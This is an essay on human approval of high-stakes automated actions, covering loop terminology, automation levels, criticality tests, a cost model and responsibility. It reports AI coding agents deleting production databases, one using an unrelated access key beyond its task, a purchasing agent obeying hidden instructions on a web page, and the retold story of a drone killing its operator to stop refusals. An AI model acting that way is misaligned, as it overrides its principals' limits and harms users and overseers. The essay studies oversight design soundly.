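# Human sign-off on mission-critical automated decisions, and how routine operations can be automated in stages

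## What "human in the loop" means and which decisions are mission-critical

Human sign-off is a person's explicit approval of a specific automated action before it takes effect. Banks, hospitals, power companies, software firms and armed forces all rely on some version of it so that someone has the chance to object before a machine makes a grave mistake. The software may be a fixed script that restarts a crashed program, or an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. Both are forms of operational automation, meaning software that takes actions to run a service, plant or organisation. The safeguard is usually called "human in the loop", but engineers, lawyers and officials use that phrase for arrangements that give the person very different amounts of power.

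### One deletion, four arrangements

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent, to move a small website to Amazon's cloud. He used Terraform, which builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what exists in a "state file". The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file across, and the agent loaded it without his noticing. That file described the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a course platform he also ran.

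The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them most cleanly. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata) that this looked logical and he did not stop it. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and every backup he could see. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) reported the case as one of a growing number of errors in AI-assisted programming.

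At the time of that announcement, Grigorev was *on* the loop, which means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the command had waited for his approval, he would have been *in* the loop, which means that the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. By default, Terraform lists everything it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", but in his timeline, Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. After the accident, he adopted a stricter arrangement than either of these, in which the agent may draft a plan, but he reads it and runs every destructive command himself.

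The remaining possibility is full automation, in which the system acts with nobody watching and people learn of the action from its effects. That is roughly what happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental companies. A coding agent working in the firm's test environment ran into a credential problem, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database and its backups. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and the hosting company's system required no confirmation. Some rental firms could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars. The hosting company later recovered the data.

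*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes "in the loop" from "on the loop" by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default but they can divert it. The practical test is to ask what would happen if the person were asleep. The action would still go ahead if they were on the loop, but not if they were in it.

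The test identifies some mislabelled designs. Under *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a scheme for controlling AI agents inside companies, the system continues an action if it is approved, terminates it if it is rejected, and terminates or holds it if nobody answers in time. A system that went ahead after the timeout would only give people a chance to stop the action, even if its makers called it an approval gate.

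Usage is often looser than this. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that many systems called "human in the loop" are really "AI in the loop", because a human makes the decision and the AI only advises. It reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI makes most decisions and calls on people selectively. Baum and Laux would count a judge who consults a risk score as in the loop, because no ruling can be issued without the judge. Their definition is more useful here because it specifies what the person can prevent.

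The labels apply to individual actions, not whole systems. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver is in the loop for the first action, on the loop for the second, and for the third can at most adjust the braking settings beforehand.

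### Approving, stopping, reviewing, answering for it

A person can approve an action, have the power to stop it, review it afterwards, or be named as accountable for it. Someone can easily have one of these roles without the others, but organisations often treat one as evidence of the rest.

The power to stop an action is useful only if there is time to use it and some sign that something is wrong. Grigorev had time but no sign of a problem, and PocketOS had neither.

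Review after the fact cannot change the action under review. A weekly audit can change how the system behaves next week, but the payment has already been sent or the file deleted. Baum and Laux add that elapsed time matters less than whether the action has taken effect. A clerk who checks the day's payments at five o'clock can still stop any that the bank has not yet released, but not one it paid out at noon. People can also exert control much earlier by setting operating limits, the bounds within which a system may act without asking. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate kind of control, since the person shapes a range of future actions and may never see any of them.

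Responsibility is tied even less closely to sign-off. Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault, although he had never signed off on the deletion. Organisations also sometimes point to overseers who have no power. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

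Someone who clicks "approve" on every request without judging any of them is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but does not provide oversight. Oversight in their sense requires that the person be prepared, and in a position, to notice problems and intervene. Laws set their own tests for oversight, which are not all the same.

### Levels of automation

Engineers were sorting these arrangements decades before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles, at a time when work at depth was reaching the limits of human divers and no robot could do it alone. They set out ten levels of automation between those extremes. In the condensed form that later writers reprint, the levels run as follows:

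| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does everything |
| 2–4 | Offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person: always, only on request, or only if it so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone |

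Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 differs in kind from the others, although on the scale it looks like just another small increase in machine authority. At level 5 the system acts only if a person approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless a person objects. The border between "in the loop" and "on the loop" therefore falls between these two levels, and a manager who moves a system from 5 to 6 to save time removes the requirement for human approval.

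The ten levels have a second weakness: they assume that a whole system is automated to the same degree. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) corrects this by dividing the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital might let software collect and interpret every scan while doctors make every decision about treatment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) similarly distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in current AI systems.

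On the night of the deletion, Grigorev's agent performed all four functions. It listed the resources in the account, judged which were duplicates, chose the command and ran it. Under his new rules, the agent can still do the first two, but Grigorev chooses and runs the commands himself.

The division matters because a person who approves at the third function depends on what the first two have produced. A sign-off probably wouldn't have saved the database if the request had contained only the agent's one-sentence rationale, since Grigorev read that sentence and found it sensible. A request that listed the resources due for destruction, including the live database, would have given him a much better chance of saving it. The EDPS illustrates the general point with a tool that police in Durham, in the north of England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers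 kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool's rating, so automating the analysis also automated much of the decision.

### Four properties of a mission-critical decision

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions, and recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. An organisation therefore needs a way to identify the decisions that need human sign-off. A mission-critical decision is one whose failure would cause severe harm or stop the organisation's essential work. Four properties help to identify such decisions.

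**Severity** is how bad the harm would be to whoever suffers it: a delayed email at one end, a death at the other.

**Reach** is how many people, systems or assets one action can affect, including whatever depends on the action's target. It needs separate treatment because a small harm to each of a million customers can ruin a company. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) shows why context matters with two scenarios in which a user gives an agent the same command, to shut down a computer at midnight. In the original scenario, the computer is running video-editing software. In the altered one, there is an intensive-care monitor.

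**Reversibility** is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an analysis of AI in software security, argues that organisations can already give machines more autonomy over actions that are reversible, verifiable and bounded, but should keep people involved where nobody can undo the consequences. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure the actions of AI agents, scores irreversibility from 0 (the action changes nothing) to 1 (nobody can undo it). Reading data scores 0.00, editing a file that keeps its old versions 0.10, deleting something with a restore path 0.70, completing a financial transaction 0.90, and permanent deletion 1.00. These scores are default judgements, not measurements, and users are expected to adjust them for backups or approval steps.

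The PocketOS case shows how much those facts can vary, even for the same instruction at the same company. Writing for the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent the same instruction through Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate and irreversible. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

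**Time available before harm** is the time between an action and the damage it causes. Being able to reverse the action only helps if it can be done within that time. Grigorev's restoration took 24 hours, which students on a course could tolerate. The same backup would have been practically useless to an ambulance dispatch centre, because people could have been harmed before the restoration finished.

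Together, these properties give a working test. A decision is mission-critical when a mistake could do severe harm, counting everyone it affects, and nobody could undo the mistake before the harm occurred. The machine's error rate is not part of the test, because a low rate is a reason to trust the machine more but does not make the remaining errors less harmful.

Waiting can also cause harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. If there isn't enough time for review, the paper assigns the action to limits that people have set in advance, because queuing for approval would guarantee a late answer. Time pressure can therefore make a decision both more dangerous and harder to submit for human sign-off.

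Other schemes classify decisions by different factors. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses only reversibility and impact, and warns that too fine a classification becomes a burden to maintain. That is a fair point for a programmer who has to write the rules, but impact alone does not distinguish one large harm from many small ones. Shang and colleagues use six factors, including whether anyone can intercept the action before it takes effect. That factor cannot help to define a critical decision, because the organisation is still deciding whether to have someone intercept the action. It does affect the danger, though. When the researchers removed the prior check from their scenarios, 52.3% of the cases in which an AI model had acted safely became unsafe.

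### Important systems, ordinary actions

The label "mission-critical" fits individual actions better than whole systems, because most of what happens inside an important system is harmless. Software that reads the temperature of a grid transformer changes nothing, however many homes the transformer supplies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades agents' actions in twelve classes and observes that, on this measure, a fully autonomous agent that can only read data poses less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a human to approve with one click. Autonomy is therefore a poor guide to danger, though the paper also notes that sensitive data can raise the risk of the reading agent.

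An unimportant project can also contain a critical action. Grigorev was working on a minor website. Against the agent's advice, he had put it in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so a routine clean-up could reach the platform's database.

Requiring human approval for every action causes delay and approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. Programmers seem to be aware of this. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", written specifications that let a coding agent work without step-by-step prompting. Of these, 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, touched live systems, moved money or reached outside the organisation.

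The table below applies the four properties to six actions. "Disputed" marks those on which reasonable people would disagree.

| Action | Severity of a mistake | Reversibility | Reach | Time before harm | Mission-critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting one server | Low, if other servers share its work | Full, within minutes | Users of one machine | Minutes | No |
| Deleting a production database | High; work may stop | Full to none, depending on backups and delays | Every user | Seconds | Yes |
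| Refunding a customer | Low | Poor once the money has gone | One customer, or thousands if a faulty rule repeats | Days | Disputed for large or bulk refunds |
| Opening a power-grid breaker | From nothing to deaths | The breaker closes again; harm from the outage may be permanent | From nobody to a city | Seconds to hours | Disputed |
| Renewing a prescription | From nothing to death, by drug and patient | The patient can stop the drug; an injury may remain | One patient per renewal | Hours to weeks | Disputed |
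| Firing a weapon | Death | None | Everyone within its effect | Seconds | Yes |

The refund shows that irreversibility alone does not make a decision mission-critical. A completed payment scores 0.90 on the insurance scale, but a shop that wrongly refunds $40 has a trivial problem. The disagreement is about how large an amount must be to be serious, and what counts as one action. A rule that issues ten thousand refunds overnight could be described as ten thousand trivial decisions, or as one serious decision made by the person who switched the rule on. The second description seems better because it has a person sign off on the rule, when there is time to think.

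People may disagree about the breaker because they have different events in mind. Protective equipment opens breakers automatically within a fraction of a second of a fault, and waiting for approval would let the fault destroy equipment or spread. Before a planned disconnection of a district, there is usually time to ask for approval, and the district may contain a hospital or someone on a home ventilator. An engineer could reasonably consider sign-off only for the planned disconnection. Another could reply that a false automatic trip at the wrong moment can black out the same district, so automatic trips need equally strict control, through limits and testing if not through approval.

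The prescription is the hardest of the three. Renewing a stable patient's blood-pressure tablets for the tenth time looks like clerical work, and a delay can do harm if the tablets run out. But renewing a blood thinner in the same way could kill a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail. Some would have a clinician approve every renewal, since a dangerous case may look routine in the record. Others would automate renewals for a list of low-risk drugs and send the rest to a clinician, accepting that the list will sometimes be wrong. Which side is right depends largely on how often busy clinicians notice the dangerous cases.

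Firing a weapon is clearly a critical decision, but people disagree about what that requires when the target is an incoming missile and there are only a few seconds to respond, too few for anyone to weigh a particular shot. A commander can approve in advance the conditions under which the system may fire. The shot then depends on a human's earlier judgement, but nobody approves it individually before the system fires.

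## The argument for human sign-off, premise by premise

The argument for having a person approve grave automated actions has five premises:

1. Automated systems will sometimes fail in ways their builders did not foresee.
2. Nobody can undo some of those failures.
3. A person who reviews proposed actions can stop a useful share of the bad ones.
4. Someone must be answerable for a grave decision.
5. Asking a person costs less than the harm it avoids.

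Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 support the practical claim that sign-off prevents enough damage to justify requiring it. Premise 4 is independent of them, because someone could accept it even if reviewers never caught an error. If reviewers catch almost nothing, the practical case fails and only premise 4 is left to support sign-off.

### Failures that nobody foresaw or can undo

A false alarm in 1980 is better evidence for premise 1 than the often-told story of a military drone that attacked its operator. In the early hours of 3 June, a screen at the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, showed two missiles approaching from submarines, then 200 eighteen seconds later, though there were none. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) recounts that the warning centre NORAD continuously sent the other command centres a message giving the number of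 incoming missiles, so that everyone could tell the circuits were working. A faulty 47-cent chip inserted the digit 2 into that number at random, so the message engineers had added to test the line also created a new way for it to fail.

Machines that learn are another reason to expect surprises. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. A neural network, as Andreas Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004), stores what it has learned in a large grid of numerical weights, and people can find out what it has learned only by testing how it behaves. Some systems also keep learning while they work. Matthias describes software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the software has to learn to keep lifts waiting there, and then to stop when the conference ends. Because it learns by trial and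 error, it cannot work without making some errors.

People also fail in ways nobody foresaw, and software with a record of a million correct decisions may well be more predictable than the employee who would review it. This objection is compatible with premise 1, which does not say that machines fail more often than people. For sign-off to help, the two only need to fail in different cases, so that one can catch what the other misses.

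An automated system can also repeat an error many times before anyone notices. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent follows them. It buys at 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. It overpays by at most about 8,300 rupees per order, but the total can reach 333,000. A clerk who misread the same page would probably have placed only one bad order.

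Nobody disputes premise 2 in its bare form, since death is irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish severe but recoverable disasters from the permanent loss of whatever recovery would need. They are writing about human extinction, but the same distinction applies to smaller cases. A firm that can survive a terrible month may not survive losing its only customer records.

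The harder objection is that engineers can reduce the number of irreversible actions, and should do that before they hire reviewers. A delay before deletion, like Railway's 48 hours, even protects customers from deletions that a reviewer would have wrongly approved. Where an organisation can easily make actions reversible, this objection is right, and sign-off should come second. But delays and backups can't reverse some harms, such as damage to a patient's kidneys or the leak of a medical file.

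Others may also react to a reversible step before it is undone. In June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's duty controller could order bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines without asking anyone. The crews could shut the engines down again, so the step was arguably reversible and carried no danger of escalation on its own. But an opponent who saw it could not have known it was only a precaution. The case for letting machines take reversible steps without human sign-off is therefore strongest when nobody else will react before the steps are undone.

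### Whether a person can stop a useful share

The most famous support for premise 3 comes from the Soviet Union. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, a satellite system that watched for American missile launches. Relations between the two countries were very bad. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. The computers reported one missile coming from the United States, then four more.

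Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the alarm. No missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that a rare alignment between the satellites' orbits and sunlight reflecting off high clouds had fooled the system.

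The case shows that a person can reject a confident but false machine output by using knowledge from outside the machine. Without recalculating anything, Petrov asked whether the output fitted what he knew about how a nuclear war would start, which the software could not take into account.

The Petrov incident does not prove that he prevented a war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the computer passed its alarm up the chain of command automatically, so he was not strictly in the loop. At least three levels of command stood between him and a decision. Accounts conflict on how those above him would have responded. Some say that Soviet strategy called for an immediate counter-attack on warning, and others that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory.

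One success also doesn't establish a catch rate, which is the share of bad proposed actions that a reviewer stops. If officers in Petrov's position caught only 2.5% of false alarms, a single trial would still succeed one time in forty, which is why the usual 95% confidence interval after one success in one trial runs from 2.5% to 100%. The evidence is even weaker than that interval suggests, because this case wasn't picked at random; people retell it because Petrov was right.

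Petrov's decision is also incomplete evidence for human review, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same call that night, and would also have dismissed a real attack. Petrov's own reasoning might have led him to reject a genuine strike that began with five missiles. To judge a reviewer, an organisation has to count the good actions the reviewer refuses as well as the bad ones the reviewer stops, and only experiments that record both can provide those counts.

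In the American false alarms of 1980, people had better information but did less well. Officers at the Strategic Air Command could see data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack. By one account they telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch either. They still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft about two minutes after the first reading. Twenty-four minutes into the 33-minute incident, an officer at the Pentagon raised the alert to a conference for serious threats. By then, according to a report to the Senate, every command post believed that the data were wrong. Another command sent up an airborne command post.

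Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The Strategic Air Command sent its crews out again, and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the other centres had ended theirs. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". That is fair as a warning, though nobody launched a weapon, and the officers did come to distrust their screens. Their checklists told them how to respond to a threat, but gave them no procedure for acting on that distrust when a display made no sense.

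#### The objection from policing

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, dispute premise 3 on different grounds. They study police use of AI and accept that human review can work for a narrow tool, such as one that estimates the chance that two photographs show the same face. The tool has a known error rate and gives a single score. The officer adds facts the tool did not have and decides whether the match makes sense, without checking the tool's calculations.

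Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI removes that division of labour. Suppose a model summarises two hundred pages of statements for a detective to approve. The detective has to read all two hundred pages to find out whether the summary omits anything, and then the model has saved no time. Otherwise, the detective is approving the summary without knowing whether it is right. Relins and Birks conclude that it is "conceptually incoherent" to promise both the saving from automating analysis and the safety of human judgement over the same analysis. Matthias noticed a version of this problem in 2004, when he discussed a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. He wrote in a footnote that if every such machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine.

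The objection is sound where checking a decision takes as much work as making it, but checking often takes less. Finding out which of several hundred cloud resources are duplicates may take an hour, whereas seeing that a live database is on the list for deletion takes seconds. Reviewing an action can often involve a narrower question than choosing it did, such as whether this is the right patient or whether the firm has paid into this account before. Petrov's question was of this kind. Organisations can also save work on some decisions and check others, by automating a thousand routine cases and having a person work through the one grave case in full.

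In reply to that last suggestion, Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can reliably pick out the grave cases in advance. A supervisor may use a summary of an incident report, which seems like a mere clerical convenience, to decide whether a child or a vulnerable adult is at risk. If the summary left something out, the omission happened at a stage that nobody classed as important. This seriously weakens any scheme that reserves sign-off for the final step. It suggests that when a grave decision rests on machine-written analysis, the person who signs needs some access to the original material, and the organisation has to accept the extra time this takes.

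Premise 3 therefore holds for only some sign-offs. It is most plausible when the reviewer has information independent of the machine and checking takes much less effort than doing the task. It is weakest when all the reviewer's evidence comes from the machine.

### Who answers for the decision

Matthias was concerned more with whom we can fairly blame when machines fail than with how often they fail. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely, and had alternatives to choose from. With ordinary devices, the operating manual determines who had control. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no one expects candles to do that.

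Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records which kinds of ground were easy to cross and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth did not command it to. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover was using data it gathered after landing. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody had enough control over the machine's action to deserve the blame for it.

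Perhaps society could accept the gap. Matthias points out that it already does so for accidents that are nobody's fault, and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Compensation may be all a customer wants after a mistaken charge, but after a wrongful arrest or a death in hospital, people usually also want an explanation, which an insurance payment does not provide. The payment also gives no particular person a reason to prevent the next case.

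Sign-off attaches a name and a time to a decision, but the named person may have had no more control than the rover's operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's action can fall on someone who had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the technology keeps its reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who absorbs the blame. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009.

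An approval button can easily create such a zone. A clerk might have to approve four hundred payments a day and see one line about each. When a fraudulent payment goes through, the log contains the clerk's name, but not the name of the manager who set the quota or the designer who chose the one line. The clerk could have refused the payment, so blaming the clerk is not entirely unfounded, but the clerk had almost no chance of knowing it was fraudulent.

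In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define more exactly what answerability requires. They propose two conditions and hold that a system must meet both.

The **tracking** condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that if the reasons or the facts changed, its behaviour would change too. One example of a tracking failure is image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It classified its pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow and the husky pictures did not. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

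The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. They need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering when the accident happens, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

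Both halves of the tracing condition must be true of the same person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. A responsibility gap opens even though everyone has acted in good faith. The same gap can easily arise in an office where the engineers know the payment software's weaknesses but a clerk signs, so no one person has both the knowledge and the responsibility.

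The two conditions give different results for Grigorev's deleted database. Tracking failed, because he wanted to remove duplicates and the agent removed live systems. Tracing was more or less satisfied, because he could understand what the tool was able to destroy and he accepted the blame.

Premise 4 supports less than its defenders often want it to. In a dispute over weapons that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, some writers insist that a person must decide shortly before each attack. Others reply that a commander who follows proper targeting procedures beforehand keeps enough control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control does not require closeness in time, but doubt that current procedures are sufficient. A general would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it could comply with the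 law in that particular place, how easily an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once. A rule that makes the general responsible for these judgments does not give the general the understanding needed to make them.

So premise 4 calls for a person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does. That person could approve each action, or could set the operating limits and answer for everything done within them. Preferring approval of each action requires a further reason, such as a good catch rate. A person can also meet both conditions and still make a bad decision. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon to carry out an unlawful attack meets both, and is guilty because of it.

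### What asking costs

Premise 5 is the only one that people can test with arithmetic. The calculation needs seven quantities for each proposed action:

- *p*: the probability that the action is bad
- *L*: the loss if a bad action goes ahead
- *d*: the catch rate
- *c*: the cost of the reviewer's time
- *D*: the cost of the delay while the action waits
- *f*: the wrongful-refusal rate, or the share of good actions that the reviewer refuses
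- *B*: the cost of refusing a good action

Without review, the expected loss per action is *p·L*. With review, the organisation pays *c* + *D* every time. Bad actions still get past the reviewer with probability *p*·(1 − *d*) and cost *L* when they do. The reviewer also refuses good actions with probability (1 − *p*)·*f*, at a cost of *B* each. Review is the cheaper arrangement when

*p·L* > *c* + *D* + *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L* + (1 − *p*)·*f·B*

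Subtracting the losses that occur either way leaves the cost test:

***p·d·L* > *c* + *D* + (1 − *p*)·*f·B***

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents on an average action, and the right side is the total cost of the review. The derivation assumes that a refusal avoids the whole loss and that having a reviewer doesn't make anyone more careless.

Suppose a system proposes one bad action in a thousand (*p* = 0.001) and a reviewer catches half of the bad actions (*d* = 0.5). If a bad action costs $5 million, review is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $5,000,000 = $2,500 per decision, which pays for about 42 hours of a reviewer's attention at $60 an hour. If a bad action costs $200, review is worth ten cents per decision, which pays for six seconds.

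On the cost side, suppose a review takes five minutes at that wage ($5), the delay costs $20, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of good actions at $500 each (about $10 on average). Review then costs about $35 per action and breaks even at a loss of about $70,000. The table shows how good a reviewer has to be at different levels of loss.

| Loss from one bad action | Value of review at a 50% catch rate | Catch rate needed to cover $35 |
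|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.10 | None is high enough; a perfect reviewer saves $0.20 |
| $50,000 | $25 | 70% |
| $100,000 | $50 | 35% |
| $5 million | $2,500 | 0.7% |

The quality of the reviewer hardly affects the answer at either end of the table. Reviewing $200 actions wastes money however alert the reviewer is, and reviewing $5 million actions is worth the cost even if the reviewer misses 99% of the bad ones. The catch rate matters mostly in the middle, where review is worth the cost if the reviewer catches 70% of bad actions but not if they catch only 50%.

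Wrongful refusals are easy to overlook because each one is small. In the example, one of a thousand proposed actions is bad, and the reviewer has an even chance of stopping it. The reviewer also refuses about twenty of the 999 good actions, so the organisation refuses some forty good actions for every bad one it stops. That is tolerable when a refusal means sending a form back, but it may not be when the action is a prescription that a patient needs tonight. Delay can also outweigh everything else if the harm occurs before the reviewer responds.

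A related model by Darapaneni and colleagues leaves out reviewers' mistakes but includes the spread of errors. The cost per action is *c*·(1 − *a*) + *h·a*·(1 + *β·a*), where *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *a* is the share of actions that go ahead without review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* is how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors do not spread, the best policy is to review everything when *h* is larger than *c* and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. With *β* = 1.5, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when *h* is 0.3*c*, but only 8% when *h* is 0.8*c*. When *h* is above *c*, every action needs review. In the simpler test, *L* should include the spread of errors, because someone who stops the purchasing agent's first bad order prevents forty overpayments.

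Darapaneni and colleagues admit that nobody has measured the quantities in their model, which leads to the most serious objection to premise 5. The cost test requires a value for *p*, but under premise 1 some failures are unforeseen, and an organisation can hardly know the probability of a failure it has not foreseen. Any precise figure is therefore a guess, and a manager who dislikes reviews can always choose a low one.

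An organisation can avoid this problem by solving for *p* instead of estimating it. With a $5 million loss, a 50% catch rate and the $35 cost, review is worth its cost unless the system proposes fewer than about one bad action in 71,000. The organisation would need good evidence of a rate that low to justify dropping review, and two thousand trouble-free actions plainly do not provide it. For the $200 loss, review would be worth its cost only if at least roughly one action in three were bad, which a few days of records would normally rule out. The objection therefore does not affect these two extreme cases, but for cases in between, the answer still depends on numbers that most organisations do not have.

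### What the cost test leaves out

A company that fills in *L* from its own accounts will leave out harm to others. The purchasing agent's bad orders also took business from the rival supplier, and could have put workers at risk if the agent had been buying safety equipment. Neither the supplier nor the workers had agreed to let an agent place the orders. The company can add those harms to *L*, but it has little financial reason to do so unless the law makes it pay. Even a complete *L* is only a total, so a $1,000 loss for each of 5,000 customers counts the same as a $5 million loss that closes one family clinic.

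The test also leaves out the person subject to the decision. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that writing about human oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system, such as the judge, doctor or caseworker. Ji is concerned with whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and change it. If software correctly refuses a claim for disability benefit, the test records no loss. Many people would still say that the claimant deserves a hearing from someone who can give reasons and might be persuaded. That supports human involvement, but an official who signs the refusal in a back office does not give the claimant such a hearing.

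For some decisions, no one can assign a value to *L*. Ji draws on the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit's idea of "opting", which means making a choice that transforms one's life and cannot be undone, while knowing what life one is giving up. A student who picks a career on an AI system's advice may come to value different things because of it, so no one can put a figure on the mistake beforehand. Ji warns that a probability or a score can make such a future look more settled than it is. A sign-off may even mislead here, because the student who clicks "accept" appears to have chosen freely among options that the system had already selected and ranked.

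Other people reject the whole calculation for decisions about killing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the view that letting a machine control whether a human being lives or dies is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine is. On this view, a human decision is necessary even if the human catches no errors, whereas under the cost test a reviewer who catches no errors has no value. If what matters is that a human being really makes the decision, an operator who approves a target in two seconds on a computer's recommendation does not meet that requirement, and a defender of the principle has as much reason to object to that sign-off as to full automation.

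Finally, the test includes the reviewer's wage but not the reviewer's personal risk. A clerk whose approvals cost $5 each may lose a job or face prosecution over one of them. Matthias called it an injustice to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control, and an organisation commits that injustice when it demands a signature without giving the signer the time, information and authority to refuse.

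## The story of the drone that attacked its operator

A much-repeated story about human sign-off describes a US Air Force test that never took place. In the story, the Air Force trains a drone in a simulator to destroy missile sites. A human operator has the authority to refuse permission to fire and sometimes does, so the drone kills the operator to stop the refusals. People usually tell it as a warning against letting armed machines act alone. The story is still useful as a thought experiment, but it supports a different conclusion.

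### How a talk became a news story

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a summit on the future of air and space combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of almost 70 speakers. He had helped to develop software that takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, and had since moved on to flight tests of autonomous aircraft.

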